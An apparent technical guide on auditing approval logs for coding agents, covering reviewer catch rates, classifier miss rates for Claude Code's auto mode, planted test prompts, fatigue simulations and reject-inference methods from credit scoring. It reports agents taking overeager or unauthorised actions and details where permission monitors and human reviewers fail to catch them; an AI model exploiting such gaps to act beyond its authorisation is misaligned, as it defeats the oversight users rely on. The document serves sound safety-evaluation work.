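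The log should keep the approval prompt as the reviewer saw it, along with the user's original request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. A reviewer who denies such a command often relies on knowledge that isn't in the prompt, and a free-text reason may be the only way to record it.

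An analyst who knows who made each decision can check whether one strict reviewer accounts for most denials, and differences in strictness can later help to bound the missing outcomes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests two warning signs in review times: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, and reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody reads a twenty-line script in half a second, while a four-minute wait may mean that the reviewer was doing something else.

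To reconstruct a prompt's position in a session, analysts should sort by timestamp and then count only the prompts that the person answered. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the sequence number restarts whenever the program does, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice.

The field that records who or what made the decision is the most important and the easiest to misread. In Claude Code's export, the code "config" covers personal rules, company policy, permission modes, permissions granted for the rest of a session, and tools that are always safe, without showing which one applied. In non-interactive sessions, an action that matches a saved rule gets the same code as the click that created the rule, so one human decision can look like hundreds. Versions before 2.1.216 recorded some technical failures as user rejections, so an analyst who treats those rows as human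 denials will be training on software errors.

These distinctions change the approval rate. Suppose a standing rule had approved 6,000 of the 7,900 approved routine commands in the running example. People would then have decided on only 2,000 commands and approved 1,900 of them, which is 95% rather than 98.75%. In practice, the share of commands approved without a person deciding may be larger. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, or chosen not to see further prompts for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

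Rows approved by a rule or in bypass mode provide no evidence about the reviewers' accuracy, so a model of their decisions should leave these rows out. They can still help to estimate harm, because nobody screened out the suspicious actions first. But people may use bypass mode mainly on projects they wouldn't mind losing. A standing rule may not reflect a considered judgement either, since Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue rather than a stable preference.

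### What a high approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

This is only suggestive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Plans are also more open to disagreement, since a user may reject a plan that isn't the best way to do the job but has little reason to object to running the tests. Distinguishing reflex from agreement requires showing reviewers a command they ought to refuse.

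Anthropic ran a check of this kind on 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. The vendor recorded the answers, and Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for the two ways the tester and the classifier could disagree. The counts for the two ways they could agree can be calculated by subtraction.

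| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (about 11.6% to 15.8%, allowing only for sampling error), and the classifier caught 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup to the classifier, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

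The 13.6% may not apply to a company's own reviewers, for several reasons. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a production system. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is impossible to tell from the results whether a few people were careful or many were occasionally careful. The early and late figures therefore also come from different people, and unless the command's position was random, those who saw it after 50 prompts may simply have been people who clicked faster. Anthropic was also studying its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default.

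The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison needs the false-denial rate as well.

The people in Yan's study who decided on every action were more careful and blocked 60% of the overreach, perhaps because they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it call the airport. Because results vary this much, a company has to measure its own catch rate, and should do so separately for different kinds of action.

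### How reviewers' mistakes get into the test data

Companies often use dangerous actions from their own logs to test a gate, so the reviewers' mistakes carry over into the test. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports a test on 52 "real overeager actions" from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of these actions, and its false-positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees.

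With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The bigger problem is that the test could include only dangerous actions that someone had noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher than the 17% estimate.

The August experiment lets us measure this effect because the researchers knew about every dangerous command. The classifier missed 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers denied (4%), 12% of those they approved, and 11% of all 1,053. If Anthropic had built its test only from the denied commands, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%. The bias in the March test could be larger or smaller, because that test also included actions that someone flagged later.

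Researchers can avoid depending on reviewers by writing the dangerous actions themselves, but they can include only the dangers they think of. In March the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In a later pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with instructions hidden in material the models read. None succeeded in auto mode. No human reviewers took part in these tests, so the results can't be compared with manual approval.

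Selection also affects Anthropic's re-grading of flagged sessions from real use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones, and the auto mode rate was lower at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the safety systems flagged every harmful session, but flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The modes would be equally safe, and the gap would come entirely from how often the systems flagged harmless sessions. Anthropic also used only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode. Those who chose manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison is consistent with auto mode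 being safer but cannot establish it.

### When the reviewer was never told the rule

The same classifier performed far worse in an independent test from spring 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They made the goal of each request clear but deliberately left its limits vague. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

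Some of these misses occurred because the classifier never checked the action. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, and these made up 36.8% of the actions. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* breaks down the results by the number of objects a request could affect. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests about a single object and 77.6% for the broadest ones, so the classifier was most likely to miss a precise action on the wrong target.

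Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the 17% from March, because the two tests used very different actions. The March cases were dangerous enough for someone to object, and the stress test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work.

A follow-up in November 2026 suggests that many of the misses involved rules the agent had never been shown. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. But of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request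 nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked for old files to be deleted but didn't say that only the user's own files could be deleted.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
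|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Showing the checkers more of the agent's surroundings helped only when the limits were also stated. In the same test across nine models, adding the output of earlier commands changed the miss rate from 58% to 62% when the limits were unstated, and from 9% to 2% when they were stated. Earlier output may show who owns a file, for example, without showing whether ownership matters.

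The researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answers, so the sentences were always complete and correct, which a real user's instructions will not be. The result still matters for an audit of human reviewers, because an auditor who knows the company's rules may count an approval as an error when the reviewer had no way of knowing the rule. The remedy is to write the rule down where reviewers can see it, since more training or a stricter gate would not address the cause. The log therefore has to preserve what the reviewer saw.

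### Agreement and fatigue

Reviewers can also disagree when they have the same information. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because approvals are so common. Two people who each approve 97% of prompts at random will agree about 94.2% of the time. If two reviewers with that approval rate agree on 95% of prompts, κ is only 0.14.

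Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language-model judges sort 125 coding-agent actions into safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Most of the actions were deliberately ambiguous, disguised or alarming in appearance. The judges were told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two judges, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate agreement. The pragmatic judge called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, roughly as their instructions asked. Attitude to risk can therefore change many labels, but this kappa does not estimate how often real reviewers agree.

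Turan also simulated fatigue. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer's accuracy is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it levels off at 20% after 65 reviews. A separate automatic guard decides which actions to send to the reviewer.

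| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the guard sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending fewer actions to the reviewer made the system safer. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which he did not fit to human data.

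The August experiment supports the decline in the catch rate but not the high starting point. Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is less than Turan's exhausted reviewer catches. If a company's reviewers are like those testers, sending them fewer prompts might raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, but most dangerous commands would still get through. A company whose reviewers start out careful has much more to gain from reducing the number of prompts. A company therefore needs to know which kind of reviewers it has before changing their workload.

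### Planting test prompts

A company can measure c and f directly by planting prompts whose right answers it already knows. The software occasionally replaces the text of a real prompt with a test command, records the reviewer's answer and then shows the real prompt. It never runs the test command or passes the answer to the agent. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. The software must mark these rows in the log so that nobody trains on them as if they were real.

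The tests should vary in kind and in how obvious the danger is, since Yan's results differed so much between actions. Some should be harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the software can fetch again, to measure the false-denial rate. For each dangerous command, the company should write down the rule that makes it dangerous and confirm that a reviewer could have known it. Placing the tests at random positions lets the company measure reviewer fatigue.

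To estimate a rate p to within ±d with 95% confidence, the number of tests required is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose the company in the running example expects its reviewers to catch about 80% of harmful uploads and wants to measure the rate to within five percentage points. It needs 0.16 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 246 harmful test uploads. If it has no estimate of the rate, it should assume 50%, which gives 385. Planting one test per session would take 246 sessions, but planting many per session would make reviewers unusually alert.

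The formula assumes independent answers, but answers from the same reviewer are correlated. If each reviewer answers m tests and the correlation between answers from one reviewer is ρ, the company should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten tests each and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of tests rises from 246 to 467, spread over 47 reviewers. To test for fatigue with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the company needs about 103 tests early in sessions and 103 late ones, before applying the same correction.

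The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the harm among denied actions. The log shows 45 harmful uploads that reviewers approved. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful uploads, those 45 are the remaining 20%, so the agent proposed about 45 / 0.2 = 225. This matches the true number in the example. Small errors in the catch rate change the estimate considerably, since a rate of 75% gives 180 and a rate of 85% gives 300. If the planted uploads are easier to spot than real ones and reviewers catch 90% of the planted ones, the estimate doubles to 450. Reviewers deny every deletion in shared storage, so the calculation for those deletions is zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

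There may not be much time to run such tests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default by November 2026. Newer logs will therefore contain fewer human decisions to check.

### Blind second reviews

Planted prompts cover only dangers that someone thought to plant. To check decisions about real actions, the company can ask a second reviewer to judge a sample of logged prompts without seeing the first decision or the outcome. The second reviewer should see the same screen as the first, because if they also see the output of earlier commands, a disagreement may reflect the extra information rather than an error.

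The sample should include far more denials than a random draw would, because only a second review can reveal wrong denials. To estimate how often second reviewers would overturn the example's 1,200 denials, to within five percentage points, the company would start with a cautious sample size of 385. Because there are only 1,200 denials, it can reduce this to 385 / (1 + 384 / 1,200), or 292. It should sample approvals separately, and calculate an overall rate by weighting the results for denials and approvals by each group's share of the log.

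Some disagreement is noise. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. People are probably inconsistent too, so showing reviewers a few of the same prompts again several weeks later helps to separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If two independent reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would both approve the same dangerous command 75% of the time. A small part of the sample should therefore go to a panel with more time, the company's written rules and the full session history. The panel may find that the policy on deletions in shared storage is too strict. Second reviewers with the same habits as the first would deny all 500 deletions again, even though 400 were harmless.

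## Estimating the outcomes of denied actions from approved ones

A company that has not planted any test prompts has only its log to work from, but it can still use reject inference, a set of methods from credit scoring. These methods all estimate P(Y = 1 | X, A = 0), the harm rate among denied actions with given features, but they differ in where they get the estimate.

### Simple rules for the missing labels

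In *hard cutoff*, a model trained on approved actions scores each denied action, and the team labels the action harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. This is a compromise between ignoring the denials and labelling them all harmful.

*Parcelling* labels denied actions using proportions instead of a threshold. The team sorts all actions into bands by predicted risk and finds the harm rate among the approved actions in each band. It multiplies that rate by a chosen factor to get the share of the band's denied actions to label harmful, then picks those actions at random. The factor allows for denied actions being riskier than approved ones with the same predicted risk. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) calls it the "prejudice factor".

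In the running example, each kind of action forms its own band.

| Method | Uploads | Uploads and routine commands | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the denials | 5% | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Label every denial harmful | 43% | 8.67% | 13.24% |
| Hard cutoff at 10% | 3% | 1.31% | no estimate |
| Parcelling with a factor of 3 | 9% | 2.28% | no estimate |
| Parcelling with a factor of 6 | 15% | 3.26% | no estimate |
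| True harm rate | 15% | 3.31% | 4.14% |

Labelling every denial harmful more than triples the overall harm rate. Hard cutoff underestimates the rate, because the model scores every upload at 5% and the team therefore labels all 600 denied uploads harmless. With a threshold of 4%, the team would have labelled all 600 harmful and estimated a rate of 43% instead of 3%.

Parcelling gets closer, but a factor of three still gives only 9% for uploads. The right factor is six for uploads and ten for routine commands, and an analyst could not work out either number from the log. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) makes this objection about lending, where the analyst also chooses the factor and cannot verify it. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) recommends caution because the method depends entirely on expert judgement when denial is not ignorable.

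A company that has measured its reviewers' catch rate, c, can calculate the factor. For actions with propensity e, it is

factor = [c / (1 − c)] × [e / (1 − e)]

For uploads, a catch rate of 80% and an approval rate of 60% give a factor of 4 × 1.5 = 6. Errors in the catch rate affect this factor as much as they affect the earlier estimate of 225 harmful uploads.

### Reweighting

Reweighting, which credit scorers also call augmentation, trains only on approved rows and adds no labels. It gives each row a weight of 1/e(X), so that the row represents all the proposals like it. Reviewers approved three in five uploads, so each approved upload counts as 1.67 uploads. Each approved routine command counts as 1.01 commands.

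The weighted harm rate for these two kinds of action is 155 / 9,500, or 1.63%. This is higher than the unweighted 1.41% because uploads now count in proportion to how often the agent proposes them. But all uploads have the same weight, so their estimated harm rate is still 5%. Reweighting corrects the mix of actions but assumes that denial is ignorable within each kind.

It also needs overlap. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to Lending Club, an American online lender. In 46% of them, the applicant's credit score was below 660. The lender funded none of these, so no funded loan can represent them, just as no approved action can represent the deletions in the running example.

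Overlap can also hold in theory but be too limited to use. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank that accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One accepted applicant received a weight of 307. The bank's 4,000 accepted loans had an *effective sample size* of 342, meaning they were about as informative as 342 equally weighted loans. Effective sample size is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each loan's weight.

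### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman published a model in 1979 for cases where decisions depend on unrecorded knowledge. Applied to an approval log, it has one equation for the decision and another for the outcome:

A = 1 if γ·X + u > 0

Y = 1 if β·X + v > 0

Here γ and β are the weights on the recorded features, and u and v represent everything relevant that the log omits. The model assumes that u and v jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, denial is ignorable. If reviewers make good use of unrecorded knowledge, ρ is negative, because the unrecorded facts that make them more likely to approve also make harm less likely.

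One version, the bivariate probit, estimates both equations together. A two-step version first fits the decision equation, then calculates λ = φ(γ·X) / Φ(γ·X) for each approved action, where φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative distribution. λ is the average of u among approved actions with those features. It is large where approval was unlikely, because such actions needed something unrecorded in their favour to be approved. The analyst then adds λ to the outcome model as an extra feature.

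Estimating ρ is the hard part. For uploads, a ρ of zero implies a harm rate of 5%, and a ρ of about −0.6 implies 15%. Both fit the log's 45 harmful approvals, 855 harmless approvals and 600 denials exactly. To choose between them, the analyst must rely on the assumed normal distribution or find a variable that affects the decision but not the harm, such as which reviewer was on duty.

### Training on inferred labels

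*Pseudo-labelling* fills in missing labels with a model's own predictions and then trains on the completed data. Doing this for every denied action adds no information. If the model estimates that 5% of uploads are harmful, it fills in the denied uploads at the same rate, and training on the completed data gives 5% again.

*Self-learning* is more selective. It labels only the cases about which the model is most confident, retrains and repeats. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, explain why this can fail: the first model is unreliable on rejected applicants because they differ from accepted ones, and later rounds learn from its mistakes. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, developed a more careful version:

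1. Train a novelty detector on the accepted cases, and discard rejected cases that are too different from them to judge or too similar to add anything.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining rejected cases and score it with a simple logistic model, whose probabilities are less extreme than those of a more powerful model.
3. Label the safest cases good and a larger share of the riskiest cases bad, and add them to the training data.
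4. Train the more powerful final model, and repeat until it stops improving.

With the settings chosen for real loans, the method ran for at most five rounds, and each round sampled 30% of the rejected cases. The first round labelled the safest 1% of the sample good and the riskiest 2% bad.

In an approval log, the filter should sensibly discard the deletions. But the method chooses cases by rank, so it labels the riskiest remaining denials, which would be uploads in the running example, as harmful even if the model gives them a low predicted risk. The number labelled would depend on the settings rather than on any evidence about denied uploads. Repeating the process is also risky. Bücker, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that reject inference can raise accuracy over a cycle of retraining while the share of bad cases caught collapses.

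Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address a related problem in medicine, where datasets often record untested patients as healthy. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the model. It starts with a model trained on tested patients and an estimate, e, of each patient's chance of being tested. At each step, Q is the true label for a tested patient and the model's current prediction for an untested one. The model then minimises

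ℓ(Q, p) + Q · ℓ(Ỹ, p·e)

where ℓ is the log loss, p is the new prediction and Ỹ is the recorded label, which is zero for untested patients. For these patients, the second term lowers the prediction, especially where testing was likely, because a test would probably have revealed an illness. If e is zero, the second term has no effect, so the method would learn nothing about deletions that reviewers always deny.

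In a simulation where a quarter of patients were tested, the method's median AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance) was 0.787. Recording untested patients as healthy gave 0.657, and leaving them out gave 0.815. But the method was more consistent. Its lowest AUC across the simulated illnesses was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for leaving untested patients out, and its accuracy differed less between patient groups. In a test on 5,301 hospital patients with simulated testing decisions, it scored 0.620 at identifying sepsis, and a model trained on the true labels scored 0.633.

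The method assumes ignorable denial, and Chang and Wiens designed it to rank cases, not to estimate probabilities. For uploads in the running example, its score settles at about 9%. The score is higher than 5% because the formula counts each recorded harm twice, so it is not a better estimate. A company that compared the 9% with its 10% limit would be misusing the score.

### A check against randomly approved loans

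Most studies of reject inference cannot test whether it worked, because they have no outcomes for rejected applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews earlier studies, and several of those that had these outcomes used the same data set of 8,168 accepted and 4,040 rejected applications.

The 2024 study by Kozodoi and colleagues is a rare exception. It used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data included 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 features for each. Monedo had also approved 1,967 other applications without scoring them, to get an unbiased sample. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. Of the accepted loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

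The researchers trained a model with each method and tested it on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans among those the model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applications | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejected applications bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
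| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman, bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Self-learning with filtering | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Self-learning with filtering did best, but it avoided fewer than two bad loans in every hundred accepted. Filtering contributed more of that gain than any other step. The other methods made little difference or did harm.

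Labelling every rejected application bad produced the worst model in the comparison, even though most of those labels were probably right. If Monedo accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, as it had historically, the figures above imply that between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

### Why better evaluation helped more than better training

Kozodoi and colleagues also tested ways of predicting how well a model would perform on all applicants. Their method, *Bayesian evaluation*, uses an existing scoring model to estimate each rejected applicant's probability of default, then randomly labels the applicant as defaulting or repaying according to that probability. It measures the new model on both accepted and rejected applicants and averages the result over many random draws of the labels.

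A *doubly robust* estimate combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the new model's error on each case. In theory, it is correct if either the weights or the second model is right. The table shows the typical difference (root mean square error) between each method's estimate and the result on the random sample.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|
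| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 percentage points |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 percentage points |
| Doubly robust | cannot be calculated | 11.7 percentage points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 percentage points |

The doubly robust estimate did worst because no rejected applicant had an observed outcome, so its error model had to learn from accepted applicants alone and extrapolate to all the rejected ones, using thousands of features. The doubly robust method also cannot produce an AUC, which is calculated by comparing pairs of applicants rather than from a separate error for each.

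The lender gained more from better evaluation than from better training. The researchers estimated that self-learning raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and that using Bayesian evaluation to choose the acceptance rate raised it by up to 5.67 points. For an average loan of $375, they estimated gains of $2.97 and $29.27, respectively. The second gain is nearly 8% of the loan, which is inconsistent with a maximum of 5.67 percentage points, so the order of the two gains is more reliable than their size.

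One reason for the difference is that a model trained on accepted loans already ranks applicants fairly well, so better training changes only some decisions. But a lender must also choose how many applicants to accept, which depends on how many will default. Estimates of that from accepted loans can be very wrong. In the researchers' simulation, the bad-loan rate estimated from accepted loans was 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%.

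Errors in individual labels also do less harm in evaluation than in training. If a method labels some good applicants bad and a similar number of bad ones good, the errors largely cancel in an average, but a model trained on those labels learns from each error. In the simulation, the best models used labels for only about 3% to 9% of the rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the full population but often gave a worse model, because so many labels were wrong.

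Poor evaluation can also waste the benefits of better training. In 2019 Kozodoi and colleagues trained many versions of a model and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted loans and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the version that did best on accepted loans was little better than choosing at random. This makes it hard to interpret the trade-off that Ribeiro and Raimundo found between AUC and measures that account for rejected applicants.

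### Borderline cases in payment fraud

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) also compared inferred labels with true ones. It describes a payment fraud system built at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which uses a language model to give each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocks those at level 4 or 5. To avoid blocking too many legitimate payments, the system looks for groups of level 4 payments it could safely release. It has no outcomes for blocked payments, so it uses the fraud rate among similar payments at level 3, which it allowed.

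Tan and colleagues tested the system by replaying 16,140 past payments, of which 813 were fraudulent. Since payments were blocked only in the replay, the researchers could repeat the test with the true labels. The system chose the same family of release rules both times. With inferred labels, it caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a conventional model, and with true labels, 15.0 points more. The inferred labels led it to release a slightly broader group of payments, probably because level 3 payments are somewhat safer than level 4 ones.

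The method only extrapolates from cases just below the cutoff to cases just above it, and the researchers do not claim to know the outcome of any particular blocked payment. An approval log usually lacks the grades this requires, but a company could add them by letting reviewers mark an approval as doubtful. Doubtful approvals would be a better guide to the outcomes of denied uploads than the average approved upload.

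### Whether the lending results apply to human review

Monedo approved loans automatically, using features that the researchers also had, so denial was probably close to ignorable. Consistent with this, the researchers settled on a parcelling factor of one after also trying two and three. A factor of one treats rejected applicants as no riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated decisions based on information hidden from the scoring model. They generated applicants with three features, gave the model only two, and replaced a growing share of its decisions with ones based on the third. Once this share passed about 20%, Heckman's model did better than self-learning. They considered that many overrides implausible for a lender that relies on automation.

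Human reviewers have no scoring model to override, and many of their decisions depend on things the log does not record, such as who owns an address. This is a weak reason to prefer Heckman's model to self-learning for actions like uploads. The simulated data came from mixtures of normal distributions, which may have suited a model that assumes normality. Heckman's model also did very badly in the simulation when recorded features explained the decisions, and an analyst cannot tell from a log whether that is the case.

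Self-learning has another disadvantage when reviewers approve most actions. In the simulations, it improved the model only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, whereas reviewers in the running example approve 88% of actions. Self-learning therefore has few denied actions to add to the training data, even though these include 70% of the harmful ones.

Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when decisions depended on hidden information, but it still did better than using accepted cases alone. It needs a reasonable probability of harm for each denied case. A lender can use its old credit scores, but a company whose only score comes from approved uploads would get the same misleading 5% again. The company would have a better starting point if reviewers recorded their estimate of the probability of harm whenever they denied an action, especially if it checked those estimates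 against cases with known outcomes.

### Using a shadow variable

A *shadow variable* can make it possible to estimate the harm rate among denied actions even when denial is not ignorable. It has to be related to the outcome but unrelated to the decision among actions with the same outcome and recorded features. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough when the outcome is also yes or no.

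Suppose a scanner checks the contents of every upload for customer data after a reviewer approves or denies it. Reviewers never see the result. Suppose also that reviewers are equally likely to approve a harmful upload whether or not the scanner flags it, and that the same is true of harmless uploads.

| Scanner result | Proposed | Approved and harmful | Approved and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 405 | 30 | 171 |
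| Not flagged | 1,095 | 15 | 684 |

Let w₁ be the number of harmful uploads proposed for each one approved, and w₀ the same ratio for harmless uploads. Each row must add up to the number proposed:

30w₁ + 171w₀ = 405

15w₁ + 684w₀ = 1,095

The solution is w₁ = 5 and w₀ ≈ 1.49. The estimated number of harmful uploads the agent proposed is therefore 45 × 5 = 225, which equals the true number.

This calculation works because the scanner is informative, with 37% of flagged uploads harmful compared with 7% of the rest. If those rates were 15.8% and 14.6%, the two equations would be almost the same. They would still give 225 with perfect data, but if one more of the 45 approved harmful uploads were flagged and one fewer harmless upload were, the estimate would fall to 148. The reverse change would make it negative. With the more informative scanner, the same two changes give 218 and 233.

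Bücker found this weakness in a published paper he had co-written about the German bank's loans. The paper used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as its shadow variable, because this number had almost no effect on the bank's decisions. But it also had almost no relation to default. The test statistic for this relation was 0.33, well short of the 10 usually required.

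According to the original estimate, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for one who would not. Bücker's reanalysis gives a 95% range from 1.6 to 630,000, though he does not claim that this range has exactly 95% coverage. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a bank that could barely identify good borrowers to one that almost never made a mistake.

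None of the bank's other 12 recorded characteristics would have been a good replacement. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but the bank relied on it to make decisions. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014, where the credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

He also proves that we should expect this. If a lender's scoring model makes the best use of the recorded characteristics to predict default, any characteristic that helps predict default will affect the decision and so cannot be a shadow variable. Characteristics that the model uses only in part cannot be shadow variables either. A characteristic can be a useful shadow variable only if it predicts default in a way that the model cannot represent at all, or if the lender built the model for a different outcome or population.

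For an approval log, the best candidates are facts that reviewers could not have seen, such as the scanner's result. Reviewers may still recognise the same dangers as the scanner, for example because a file name mentions customers. They would then catch flagged harmful uploads more often than unflagged ones, and the calculation would give the wrong answer. The company can test for this by planting flagged and unflagged harmful uploads and comparing the catch rates.

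## Evaluating a new approval policy on an old log

Before a company changes who or what approves its agent's actions, it has to predict how the new policy would perform. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation* because the data come from a different policy, in this case the reviewers' past decisions. The prediction is easy if the new policy only blocks more actions, but hard if it approves any that the reviewers denied.

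### Policies that only block more

Suppose the company keeps its reviewers and adds a second check, which can block actions they have approved but can't approve actions they have denied. The log contains the outcome of every action this check could affect, so the company can evaluate it by counting those outcomes. Blocking all 900 approved uploads would have stopped 45 harmful actions and 855 harmless ones. Blocking only the approved uploads that the content scanner flagged would have stopped 30 harmful actions and 171 harmless ones. At the earlier values of +1 for a harmless action and −10 for a harmful one, blocking every upload gives a net loss of 405, while blocking only the flagged ones gives a net gain of 129.

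These counts assume that blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes later. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption is safe if a block ends the session and the agent does not know about the check in advance. An analyst can then replay each logged session up to the first action the check would block. In a test with an agent in a command-line sandbox, the replay predicted harm in 3.9% of sessions, and live runs produced harm in 3.0%. The researchers counted this as a match because they allowed a margin of three percentage points, which is generous for such a low rate. When they told the agent about the check, 181 of 400 live sessions aborted, more than the replay had predicted.

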